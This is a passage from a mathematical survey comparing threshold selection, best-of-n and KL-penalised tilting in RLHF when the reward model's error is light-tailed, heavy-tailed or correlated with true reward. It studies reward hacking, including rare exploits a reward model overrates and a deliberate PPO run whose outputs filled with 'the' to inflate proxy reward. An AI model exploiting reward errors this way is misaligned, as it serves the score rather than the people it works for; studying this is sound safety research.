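The tilt has the larger error share in every row, but at the weakest level of selection it also gives more true reward. A smaller fraction of its score increase is true reward, but the increase is 1.16, compared with 0.52 for the threshold. The two schemes give equal true reward at about 0.55 nats, which corresponds to keeping about 58% of outputs, and the threshold gives more when selection is stronger.

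The reversal happens because average true reward barely rises beyond a score of about 3. A threshold at 3 removes every output below that score and keeps the rest in their original proportions, which is close to ideal when higher scores no longer indicate better outputs. The tilt favours a score of 12 over a score of 6, although the two differ almost entirely in error. At 4.50 nats its average score is about 8, yet 15% of its outputs score below 2, where average true reward is still rising. Of the tilt's 4.50 nats, 4.13 come from changing the distribution of error.

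### Why true reward stops rising

The exponential tail of the error causes the ceiling. An output with true reward v below t passes with probability exp(v − t), so one extra point of true reward makes it e times as likely to pass, however high the threshold is. Once t is well above nearly all values of V, thresholding reweights the distribution of V by exp(v). The tilt approaches the same distribution as β approaches 1, so both schemes have the same ceiling.

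El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Past a certain threshold, the expected goal is constant and the goal's correlation with the measure is zero. If the average error is 0.1, their formula gives a constant of 0.90, reached by keeping the top 10% of outputs. Keeping fewer raises the measure but leaves the expected goal unchanged.

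With a normal V, the ceiling on the gain in true reward is Var(V) divided by the average error. In the main example both are 1, so the ceiling is 1. If the average error were 0.1, the ceiling would be 10 standard deviations of true reward, far more than any practical amount of selection could reach. So an exponential tail matters in practice only when large errors are comparable to the differences in true reward between outputs.

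The result also depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to that of true reward. If V is also exponential with mean 1, V and X are interchangeable, so m(r) is the straight line r/2, as in the earlier 0-or-1 example. Both schemes then have an error share of 50%, and expected true reward rises without limit as the score rises. If V is exponential with mean 2 and X with mean 1, expected error levels off at 2 as the score rises, m is concave, and the threshold has the larger error share. With exponential error, the threshold therefore has the smaller error share when true reward has a thinner tail than the error, as a normal distribution does.

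### When stronger selection gives unlimited true reward

Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem for each scheme about when true reward grows without limit. In both, they assume that V and X are independent and that V has no upper bound.

Their Theorem 6 covers threshold conditioning. It requires V to have a finite mean and the tail of X to thin out faster than any exponential, in the sense that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

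Under these conditions, the expected true reward of the kept outputs goes to infinity as the threshold t rises. For any level c, an output whose true reward is below c needs an error of at least t − c to pass, while an error of t − c − 1 is always enough for an output whose true reward is above c + 1. As t rises, the condition makes errors of at least t − c vanishingly rare relative to errors of at least t − c − 1, so the share of kept outputs with true reward below c goes to zero. This holds for every c, so the average true reward grows without bound.

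For standard normal error, the ratio in the condition is 0.023 at t = 3 and 0.0034 at t = 5. For exponential error with mean 1 it is always 0.37, so the lower group never disappears. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum post containing an earlier version of the theorem, notes that the proof works with any fixed step in place of 1, and that the average may have no limit when the error's tail falls in very large jumps.

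Kwa and colleagues checked the normal case by simulating best-of-n with n from 1 to 65,536. True reward had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal error, true reward rose steadily as n grew.

Their Theorem 4, which covers tilting, assumes that V and X are both light-tailed and that R has a continuous distribution. It concludes that expected true reward under the RLHF optimum goes to infinity as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. The exponential example contradicts the theorem as stated, because exponential error is light-tailed under the paper's definition, yet true reward never exceeds 1.

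The proof assumes that the tilted policy exists for every penalty. With exponential error of mean 1, it exists only for β below 1, which means a penalty coefficient above 1. At smaller coefficients the RLHF objective has no maximum, because policies that favour ever larger errors can raise the expected score by more than the penalty subtracts. For β below 1, expected true reward is β.

The theorem holds if the averages of exp(sV) and exp(sX) are finite for every positive s, as they are for normal variables. The tilt then exists at every strength β and multiplies the probability of true reward v by a factor proportional to exp(βv), whatever the error's distribution. This raises the probability of a true reward above c + 1, relative to one below c, by a factor of at least exp(β). That factor grows without limit as β increases, so the argument from Theorem 6 applies.

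This boundary matters less when the developer fixes the KL divergence instead of the penalty. In the exponential example, the divergence goes to infinity as β approaches 1, so any finite divergence can be matched exactly by some tilt. Thresholding and tilting can therefore always be compared at equal divergence, but as the divergence grows, true reward approaches 1 without exceeding it.

Independence alone guarantees only that the error share is at most 100% under either scheme. Neither scheme's multiplier decreases as the score rises, so outputs with higher true reward receive an average multiplier at least as large as others, and expected true reward can't fall. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this for thresholds.

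### Scores that add up many parts

The differences between the schemes shrink when the score is a sum of many independent light-tailed parts, as it might be if each step of a long answer contributed its own true reward and its own error. This follows from the Gibbs conditioning principle of statistical physics, which Broniatowski and Cao (2013) give in its simplest form in *Light tails*. If many independent parts have the same light-tailed distribution, and we condition on their average being at least a, where a is above the ordinary mean, then the distribution of any one part approaches an exponential tilt with mean a as the number of parts grows. For this form to hold, exponential averages need to be finite only for exponents near zero, and tilting must be able to raise the mean as far as needed. Exponentially distributed parts satisfy both conditions.

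Conditioning and tilting both leave the mix of outputs at a given total score unchanged. Conditioning produces totals just above the cut-off. Tilting produces totals that vary by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of parts, which is small relative to the total. Both schemes therefore select almost the same score per part, and so almost the same mix of true reward and error.

Cator and Ferrari (2025), in *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, prove a version of the principle for parts with different distributions and use normal variables to show when it can fail. If the total variance stays bounded as parts are added, conditioning on the sum reduces each part's variance while tilting leaves it unchanged, so the two never agree. The earlier Gaussian example is such a case because it has only two parts, V and X, which is why the threshold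 could produce a correlation of −0.81. They also note that when the parts have no finite exponential moments, the excess can collect in a single part, which physicists call condensation.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of result to language models, with best-of-n in place of a threshold. It assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Under these assumptions, the tokens remain independent after tilting but not after best-of-n. In an example with two-token outputs and n = 2, the token with the highest reward fills both positions 7.8% of the time under best-of-n. If the positions were independent with the same token frequencies, this would happen 11.2% of the time. A threshold creates the same kind of negative relation between V and X.

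For long outputs, the difference per token between best-of-n and the tilt disappears. Yang and colleagues let the number of draws grow exponentially with length, which keeps the budget per token fixed, and prove that the token frequencies under best-of-n converge to those of the tilt. The expected reward per token also converges, so the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by length, goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's result, described earlier, extends this to models with memory, where each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text.

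The required number of draws soon becomes impractical as outputs get longer. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, an output of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 1,000 tokens needs about 10⁴³. The theorems are therefore more useful for explaining why the methods resemble each other than for describing best-of-16 on a long answer. The methods can also behave similarly on short outputs. Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and found that best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the matching tilt for every n up to 1,000.

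The two schemes can agree and both have a high error share. Suppose each part has the normal true reward and exponential error from the earlier example, with a budget of 0.27 nats per part. With a single part, the error share is 34% for the threshold and 63% for the tilt. With many parts and a threshold on the total, both shares approach 63%. The threshold loses its advantage because it constrains only the sum, so one part with a very large error can make up for several ordinary ones.

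If the total budget stays fixed while the number of parts grows, total true reward and total error both become approximately normal, by the central limit theorem. The error share under either scheme then approaches error's share of the total variance, which is 50% in this example. With 4.50 nats spread over 100 parts, the error share is 55% under the tilt, compared with 88% when the whole budget is spent on one part. Under the threshold, the share for 100 parts is about 54%, by a normal approximation corrected for skew.

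Real reward models usually give one score to a whole answer, and some of their errors, such as a preference for a confident tone, affect the whole answer. If such an error is exponential and large relative to the combined spread of the rest of the score, adding more small parts doesn't average it away, and the single-part results are the better guide.

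## Heavy-tailed error and rare exploits

With exponential error, the tilt exists only below a certain strength. With heavy-tailed error that is independent of true reward, Z is infinite for every positive β, so the tilt doesn't exist at any strength and the RLHF objective has no maximum at any penalty coefficient. A threshold can still keep any fraction of outputs, so we need a cap on the error before we can compare the two schemes.

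### High scores at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues construct policies that exploit a heavy tail. Their Theorem 1 takes any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean and finds another with a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the first as small as we like. The construction has four steps:

1. Shift the scores so that their mean is zero. Choose a number c and a much larger cut-off t.
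2. Scale up all probabilities above t by one common factor, so that they total c/t. Scale down the rest evenly.
3. Scores above t average more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the new mean. The losses elsewhere vanish as t grows, so the expected score rises by about c or more.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(R > t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/P(R > t)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero.

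For the earlier power law, where a score exceeds x with probability 1/x², the construction with c = 10 and t = 1,000 raises the share of scores above t from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats, and the expected score rises by 20. This rise is 2c because scores above t average 2t. With t = 1,000,000, the expected score still rises by 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

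This isn't possible with lighter tails. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, log(1/P(R > t)) equals t, so a rise of c requires about c nats however large t is. For a standard normal distribution, it requires about ct/2 nats, which grows with t.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any distribution over finished outputs can be produced by a policy that picks one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues multiply each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. This keeps the divergence between the policies no larger than the divergence between the score distributions, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds.

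If the true reward V is light-tailed, a small divergence can't move its average far. For a standard normal V, the √(2K) bound given earlier allows a gain of at most 0.017 at 0.00015 nats. So, by Corollary 1, if V is light-tailed and errors make R heavy-tailed, there are policies whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero and their expected true reward approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The result doesn't require V and X to be independent.

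These results show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence and the proxy reward would more likely both keep growing, in which case true reward could rise too. They did produce the failure once on purpose, by training a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and adding a heavy-tailed error to the reward based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the KL penalty towards a fixed target, but the proxy reward still passed 10⁹ and the outputs filled with "the". They note that the result depends on training settings, and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

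### Thresholds under heavy-tailed error

For thresholds, Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that the expected true reward of the kept outputs returns to its base-policy average as t grows. The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, plus three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent copies of X. In other words, a large sum almost always comes from one large term.
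- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p above 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

An output with true reward v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. When the error is heavy-tailed and t is high, a little extra true reward barely changes the chance of passing, because the tail probability is nearly the same at t − v as at t. Under the 1/x² power law, an output with v = 2 is 1.56 times as likely to pass as one with v = 0 when t = 10, but only 1.04 times as likely when t = 100. For exponential error with mean 1, the ratio is 7.4 at every threshold above 2.

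To make this precise, the proof splits the possible values of V into four regions, using a margin h(t) that grows slowly with t. For the power law, h(t) = √t works.

- **V below −h(t).** These values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
- **V between −h(t) and h(t).** The chance of passing is nearly the same throughout, so selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged. In the limit, nearly all kept outputs are here.
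- **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** These outputs need both V and X to be fairly large, which is far rarer than one very large error.
- **V above t − h(t).** Here true reward does most or all of the work. Each such output adds about t to the total, so it isn't enough for these outputs to be rare among those kept. Their share must shrink faster than 1/t, which is what the third condition ensures.

True reward improves before it declines. With a standard normal V and the 1/x² power law for X, the gain in true reward peaks at about 0.85 when the threshold keeps roughly the top fifth of outputs. It then falls to 0.66 for the top 8%, 0.20 for the top 1% and 0.02 for the top 0.01%. At a high threshold t, the gain is approximately 2/t. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1.

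They also explain why better outputs can have lower scores among those kept. Under the 1/x² law, errors above a level y average 2y. An output with true reward v needs an error above t − v to be kept, so its average score if kept is v + 2(t − v) = 2t − v, which falls as v rises. With lognormal error, the expected goal in their numerical results rises, falls and then rises to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, Theorem 5 implies that it can't last, because the lognormal is subexponential and their goal is bounded.

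Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for best-of-n in *Whether or Where?*, assuming bounded true reward and independent error. If the error exceeds x with probability of about 1/x^ν, the gain in true reward eventually shrinks roughly like n^(−1/ν), so it shrinks faster when the tail is heavier (smaller ν). In their simulations with up to 512 draws, true reward clearly started to fall for ν between 2.5 and 6, but it was still rising at ν = 30, where the theory predicts a fall at a larger n than they tested. In most of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed simulations, true reward peaked at around n = 100 to 1,000. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above the base average.

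### Capping a power-law error

To compare the schemes, suppose the error X follows the 1/x² power law, except that we count any value above a cap B as B. With this cap, the exponential tilt exists at every strength. Now suppose we hold the KL divergence at K and raise B.

Errors at the cap have base probability 1/B². For large B, the tilt spends almost its entire budget on outputs with errors near the cap. If it gives them a total probability p, the cost is about p · log(pB²), or roughly 2p · log B. So

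p ≈ K / (2 log B).

This probability falls very slowly as the cap rises. To reach it, the tilt must multiply the probability of these outputs by about pB². Its multiplier at the cap is about exp(βB), because Z stays close to 1. Setting the two equal gives

β ≈ 2 log(B) / B.

With a standard normal V, the tilt's gain in true reward is exactly β, which goes to zero as B grows. Its gain in error is roughly pB, or KB/(2 log B), which goes to infinity. The tilt's error share therefore approaches 100% at any fixed divergence.

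A threshold at 3 keeps 17% of outputs, which is 1.76 nats. The table gives the matching tilt for three caps.

| Cap B | Tilt: gain in true reward | Tilt: gain in error | Threshold: gain in true reward | Threshold: gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.081 | 26 | 0.84 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 160 | 0.84 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 1,160 | 0.84 | 2.4 |

The threshold's results barely change because an output with an error of 100 passes a threshold of 3 just as easily as one with an error of 10,000. Its error share is 74%, which is high, but it keeps its gain in true reward however far we raise the cap. It loses that gain only if we also make the threshold stricter. (Far enough above B, true reward rises again, because no error is then large enough to carry an output past the threshold by itself.)

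The tilt fails here because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the factor by which an output's probability is multiplied, while the gain in score grows in proportion to the error. Doubling the cap doubles the gain from an output at the cap, but making outputs at the new cap as common as those at the old one adds only a little more KL divergence.

### A rare exploit

A light-tailed error can also cause this problem. Suppose V is standard normal and X is 10 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, independently of V. One output in a thousand is then an exploit, meaning that it contains something the reward model badly overrates, such as a phrase that it always scores highly. Exploits are as good as other outputs on average, and the error is light-tailed because it is bounded.

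| KL (nats) | Kept fraction | Scheme | Exploits among selected outputs | Gain in true reward | Gain in error | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.61 | 1% | Threshold | 10% | 2.43 | 0.99 | 29% |
| 4.61 | – | Tilt | 71% | 0.78 | 7.1 | 90% |
| 6.91 | 0.1% | Threshold | 100% | 0.00 | 9.99 | 100% |
| 6.91 | – | Tilt | 95% | 1.00 | 9.5 | 91% |
| 9.21 | 0.01% | Threshold | 100% | 1.75 | 9.99 | 85% |
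| 9.21 | – | Tilt | 100% | 2.15 | 9.99 | 82% |

At 4.61 nats, the threshold is far better. It makes each kept output 100 times as likely, so exploits can rise from 0.1% to at most 10%. The other 90% passed because of their true reward. The tilt has no such limit, and with β of about 0.78 it makes exploits about 710 times as likely on average, which accounts for 4.3 of its 4.6 nats.

At 6.91 nats, the order reverses and the tilt gives the higher true reward. The threshold now keeps a fraction of outputs equal to the probability of an exploit. Almost every exploit outscores almost every other output, so the threshold keeps only exploits. It keeps them whatever their true reward, so its gain in true reward disappears. The tilt still gives about 5% of its probability to ordinary outputs. Putting all of it on exploits would take about half a nat more, and the tilt instead uses that half nat to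 favour higher true reward among both exploits and ordinary outputs. The two schemes give equal true reward at about 6.6 nats, where the threshold keeps 0.135% of outputs.

With still stricter selection, both schemes are left with only exploits, which differ only in true reward. The comparison is then the same as the Gaussian one in the previous section, except that about 6.9 nats have already been used.

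The expected error m(r) also explains the reversal. It is close to 0 at ordinary scores, jumps to 10 at a score of about 5.7 and stays there. This makes it convex below the jump and concave above it, so the curvature rule doesn't favour either scheme overall. A threshold well below the jump averages the exploits with many good outputs, while a threshold at the jump keeps only the exploits.

If exploits have base probability p and outscore all other outputs, a threshold that keeps a larger fraction q makes them p/q of the selected outputs. A developer who is confident that exploits are rarer than one in a million can therefore keep the top 1% and expect at most one exploit in 10,000 selected outputs. Knowing that exploits are rare isn't enough to bound their rate under exponential tilting, because that rate also depends on how much the reward model overrates them.

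Best-of-n has similar protection, since n draws contain an exploit with probability at most np. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward models differ only in how true reward relates to score within the top fraction δ of scores, their expected true rewards under best-of-n differ by at most nδ times the range of true reward. Tests with small n therefore reveal almost nothing about very rare exploits.

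In this example, exploits are no worse than other outputs. If they were, every gain in true reward in the table would be lower.

### When true reward is heavy-tailed too

Theorem 5 treats V and X symmetrically, so we can swap them. If true reward has a sufficiently heavier tail than error, the expected error returns to its base average as the threshold rises, and the error share goes to zero. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post that introduced these results, also considers the case where true reward and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution. A very high score then consists almost entirely of true reward or almost entirely of error, with equal probability.

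For power laws, the outcome depends on the exponents. If V and X both exceed x with probability proportional to 1/x², neither one's share of the selected reward goes to zero. Doubling true reward makes its extreme values four times as common, and the error share then approaches 20%.

A difference in exponents matters more, but true reward returns to its base average only if the exponents differ by more than one. Suppose P(V > x) falls like 1/x^2.5 and P(X > x) like 1/x². As the threshold t rises, the fraction of kept outputs that pass because of their true reward shrinks like 1/√t, but each has a true reward of about t, so their contribution to expected true reward grows like √t. Expected error grows like t, so the error share goes to 100%. The selected outputs still keep getting better on average, so a developer who watched only the error share would stop raising the threshold too early.

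Even a large difference in tail exponents can have little effect until selection is very strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a goal and a much smaller discrepancy whose probabilities of exceeding x fell roughly as 1/x⁶ and 1/x^2.5, respectively. The expected value of the goal began to fall only when selection kept fewer than about one case in four million.

If we cap V and X at the same large B, the tilt follows the same pattern. It uses its budget to add probability near the caps, in proportion to how common such values are under the base policy, so most of the gain is in whichever variable has the heavier tail.

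For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. As n grows, the selected answer increasingly comes from the group whose scores have the heavier upper tail. If the error is independent of correctness, correct answers have the same score distribution as wrong ones, shifted up by a constant. That shift makes no difference far out in a power-law tail, so with power-law error the chance of selecting a correct answer goes back to the base rate as n grows, as in Theorem 5.

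### Clipping the score

One remedy is to clip the score, so that everything above some level C counts as C. The tilted distribution is then well defined at every strength β, and all outputs above C get the same multiplier. As β grows, tilting on the clipped score approaches conditioning on a score of at least C.

In the rare-exploit example, clipping scores at 3 reduces exploits under the tilt at 4.61 nats from 71% to 23% of selected outputs and raises the gain in true reward from 0.78 to 2.2. The threshold that keeps 1% of outputs still does slightly better, with 10% exploits and a gain of 2.43. Clipping does not change which outputs pass this threshold, because its cut-off of 2.37 is below 3.

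*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar benefit in PPO training. Lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced the proxy reward but improved the model's win rate, much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did. Its experiments also favoured rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off gradually, so a smooth curve may work better than a hard cap.

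Clipping loses a lot of true reward when true reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the score has no error and V follows the 1/x² power law. Keeping the top 0.01% of outputs gives an average true reward of 200. If we clip scores at 10, all outputs above 10 tie, and choosing among them at random gives an average of only 20. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, but an agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for a large gain as for an enormous one, and likewise for losses. Kwa and colleagues also point out that clipping can do little harm when the reward wasn't exactly the intended one anyway, as in Atari research, where clipping each change in score to between −1 and 1 is common.

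Choosing a clipping level is also difficult. It should be below the point where high scores stop reflecting true reward, but that point can't be found from the scores alone, and a level just below it may still be too high. In the rare-exploit example, scores reflect true reward almost perfectly up to about 5, but with clipping at 5, 67% of the tilted outputs at 4.61 nats are still exploits. The gain in true reward is about 0.61, down from 0.78 without clipping, because all exploits now tie and the tilt no longer gives more weight to the better ones.

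### Guarantees without clipping

Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one that charges more for large multipliers w. One such penalty is Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, it is

(1/(α − 1)) · log(average of w^(α−1) over selected outputs).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the logarithm of the largest multiplier as α goes to infinity. For threshold conditioning, it is log(1/q) at every order.

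Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy with the highest expected score for a given Rényi divergence. Unless the budget is large enough to put all probability on the top-scoring outputs, the best multiplier is zero below some cut-off t and proportional to

(r − t)^(1/(α−1))

above it. At α = 2 the multiplier rises in a straight line. As α goes to infinity the exponent goes to zero, and the policy becomes threshold conditioning. As α falls to 1 it becomes the exponential tilt, where that exists. The two schemes are therefore opposite ends of one family, and the orders in between trade some of the tilt's higher expected score for some of the threshold's resistance to extreme errors.

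Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the rise in expected proxy reward, provided that the probability of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a scale factor, for some positive θ. The bound on the rise grows like the divergence raised to the power 1/θ. For best-of-n, the rise is at most of order (log n)^(1/θ). When θ is below 1, the result covers some heavy-tailed distributions for which bounding the KL divergence would not bound the rise. It does not cover power laws or the lognormal, whose tails are heavier than exp(−x^θ) for every positive θ.

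A standard inequality due to Hölder fills part of this gap. With k = α/(α − 1), the expected size of the error after selection is at most

exp(D/k) · (base-policy average of |X|^k)^(1/k),

where D is the Rényi divergence of order α. For the 1/x² power law, this is finite only when α is above 2, so a straight-line multiplier is not quite cautious enough. For threshold conditioning, k is 1 and the bound is simply the base-policy average of |X| divided by q. In the capped example it gives at most 11.6, compared with an actual average error of 4.4. These bounds limit how much error selection can add, but they don't guarantee any true reward. Under Theorem 5, a strict threshold satisfies the bound and still gains almost nothing.

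Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties in training. They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to a power of up to 10 and keeping their signs, and they measured quality with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed as training continued, while with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they trained a model to find strings of tokens that a reward model overrates. However, they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger overall penalty.

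Raising the scores to a power doesn't change their order, so it would not have affected best-of-n or threshold conditioning that keeps a fixed fraction of outputs.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the reweighting for each prompt, between exponential and linear, according to the estimated tail of its scores. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail in that paper means that many outputs score close to the maximum, so its advice to be cautious under heavy tails addresses a different problem from the one here. Like any method that uses only scores, it can't distinguish a long tail that comes from true reward from one that comes from error.

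## Error that is correlated with true reward

Most of the examples so far assumed that the error is independent of true reward, so selection couldn't push expected true reward below the base policy's average. If the error depends on true reward, selection can push it below that average, and the two schemes can lower it by different amounts.

### Independent error cannot do worse than the base policy

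Let g(v) be the average multiplier that a scheme gives to outputs with true reward v. If the error is independent of v, g never decreases as v rises, and this also holds for best-of-n.

Now draw two outputs independently from the base policy, with true rewards v₁ and v₂. The product

(v₁ − v₂) · (g(v₁) − g(v₂))

is never negative, because both factors have the same sign or one of them is zero. Its average is twice the covariance between V and g(V). That covariance equals Cov(V, w), which is the change in expected true reward, so the change can't be negative.

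The proof works whenever better outputs are at least as likely as worse ones to score above any given level, which is a weaker condition than independence of error and true reward. A reward model that overrates good outputs more than bad ones meets this condition. So does one that overrates bad outputs slightly more, as long as better outputs still tend to score higher.

Even when the error is independent, true reward can fall from an earlier peak, as it did with power-law errors and rare exploits. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that "catastrophic" is the wrong word for returning to the base average, where the developer started. The reply in the comments was that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a training method has failed if it leaves a model no better aligned than before.

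The assumption that error is independent of true reward is hard to defend for real reward models. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* says that more complicated plans will probably have both larger effects and less reliable ratings, although some very good outputs, such as formal proofs, are unusually easy to check. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. If error were also independent of true reward, light tails should prevent overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence may explain this, since a policy optimised for high error may produce features that people actively dislike. They mention that another possible explanation is heavier tails, either in OpenAI's reward models or beyond the reach of their own search.

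### When reward and error are jointly normal

Let V and X be jointly normal with standard deviations σV and σX and correlation ρ. The expected error at a score is still a straight line, as in the independent case, so both schemes have an error share equal to its slope:

error share = (σX² + ρσVσX) / (σV² + σX² + 2ρσVσX).

True reward falls when Cov(V, R) = σV² + ρσVσX is negative. That happens when

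ρ < −σV/σX.

This can happen only if the error varies more than true reward, because ρ can't be below −1. The table uses σV = 1 and σX = 2, with selection again at 4.605 nats, or the top 1%.

| Correlation of V and X | Error share | Correlation of V and R | Change in true reward, threshold | Change in true reward, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.81 | +2.16 | +2.45 |
| 0 | 80% | 0.45 | +1.19 | +1.36 |
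| −0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 108% | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| −0.9 | 157% | −0.68 | −1.80 | −2.05 |

At ρ = −0.6, the variance of the score R is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6 and the covariance of the error X with R is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, so the error's share is 2.8/2.6, or 108%. Each extra point of score lowers true reward by about 0.08 points. The tilt lowers true reward slightly more than the threshold does because it reaches a higher score. That was an advantage when higher scores meant better outputs.

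A developer could catch this kind of failure before selecting anything, because true reward falls only if V and R are already negatively correlated in the base policy. Several hundred labelled outputs would usually be enough to detect a correlation of −0.12. A jointly normal model therefore can't describe a reward model that works well on ordinary outputs but fails under strong selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study thresholds in the jointly normal case without El-Mhamdi and Hoang's assumption of independence. They conclude that the result is still the "benign" Goodhart effect described earlier. But they assume that the goal has a larger variance than the discrepancy, which makes Cov(V, R) positive. Without that assumption, the same formula shows that the expected goal falls without limit as the threshold rises whenever ρ is below −σV/σX.

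They also report that negative covariance improves the expected goal at a given threshold. This holds under their variance assumption, but partly because negative covariance narrows the spread of scores, so the same threshold keeps fewer outputs. If we hold the kept fraction fixed, the effect can reverse. With σV = 1 and σX = 0.5, the expected goal at a high threshold is about 0.94 times the threshold when ρ = −0.4, compared with 0.80 when ρ = 0. But if we keep the top 1% of outputs in each case, the gain in true reward is 2.31 at ρ = −0.4 and 2.38 at ρ = 0.

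### An example that correlation misses

Two variables that are not jointly normal can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in ways that matter for selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise, X is 0. The error is light-tailed, and it is unbiased, meaning it averages zero at every level of true reward.

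Their footnote says that expected true reward among the kept outputs goes to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1. An output with true reward v inside the noisy band passes a high threshold t with probability roughly proportional to

exp(−(t − v)²/8).

Expanding the square shows that this depends on v through exp(tv/4 − v²/8). As t rises, exp(tv/4) grows more steeply with v, so the kept outputs concentrate near v = 1, the top of the band. Outputs outside the band have no error, so they pass only if V is at least t. The probability of that shrinks like exp(−t²/2), much faster than the exp(−(t − 1)²/8) for outputs at the top of the band.

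Exponential tilting has the same limit. Averaging exp(βX) over the error X multiplies the weight of outputs in the band by an extra factor of exp(2β²), while tilting on V alone multiplies the total weight of outputs outside the band by at most exp(β²/2). As β grows, the band therefore gets nearly all the probability, and within it the factor exp(βv) pushes true reward towards 1.

| Threshold t | Kept fraction | KL (nats) | True reward, threshold | True reward, tilt |
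|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 2.96 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.54% | 5.23 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.00004% | 14.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

When only outputs above a threshold are kept, raising the threshold makes true reward rise, drop by more than half and then slowly climb towards 1. The drop occurs because outputs with V above 1, which pass a threshold of 1 even with zero error, rarely pass a threshold of 3.

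The main point of the example still holds after the correction, because true reward stays bounded. If the error had variance 4 at every level of true reward, true reward would rise without limit, by a fifth of a point for each point of score. Making the reward model perfectly accurate on the best and worst outputs therefore makes strong selection much less useful. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that the good results under independent light-tailed error are fragile, because they depend on the reward model overrating good outputs as much as it overrates bad ones.

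The limit is the upper edge of the noisy band. If the noise instead affects outputs with V between −2 and −1, the limit is −1 under both schemes, by the same argument. The selected outputs are then worse than the base policy's, even though the error is still unbiased and light-tailed.

### Unbiased error that does unlimited harm

A construction by Drake Thomas, a co-author of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, removes the lower limit on true reward. It solves an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* to find an unbiased error that makes strongly selected outputs worse than random ones. True reward V has density ½·exp(−|v|), so positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely. The error is zero when V is zero or more. When V is a negative value v, the error is v² − v or its negative, with equal probability.

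A bad output with the positive error scores v + (v² − v) = v². An output with true reward −3 therefore scores 9 half the time, while a good output needs a true reward of 9 to score 9. Good outputs pass a threshold t with probability ½·exp(−t), and bad ones pass with probability ¼·exp(−√t). The probability for bad outputs shrinks much more slowly as t grows.

A threshold of 1 keeps 28% of outputs and raises expected true reward from 0 to 0.67. A threshold of 4 keeps 4.3% and lowers it to −1.3, and a threshold of 9 keeps 1.3% and lowers it to −3.9. Expected true reward goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

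The error doesn't need a large spread to have this effect. Let A = v² − v, and suppose the error on bad outputs is A with probability 1/(1 + A²) and −1/A otherwise. The error still averages zero, and its variance is exactly 1 at every negative v. Bad outputs now reach a score of v² less often, but only by a factor that shrinks like a power of t, so good outputs still become far rarer among those that pass.

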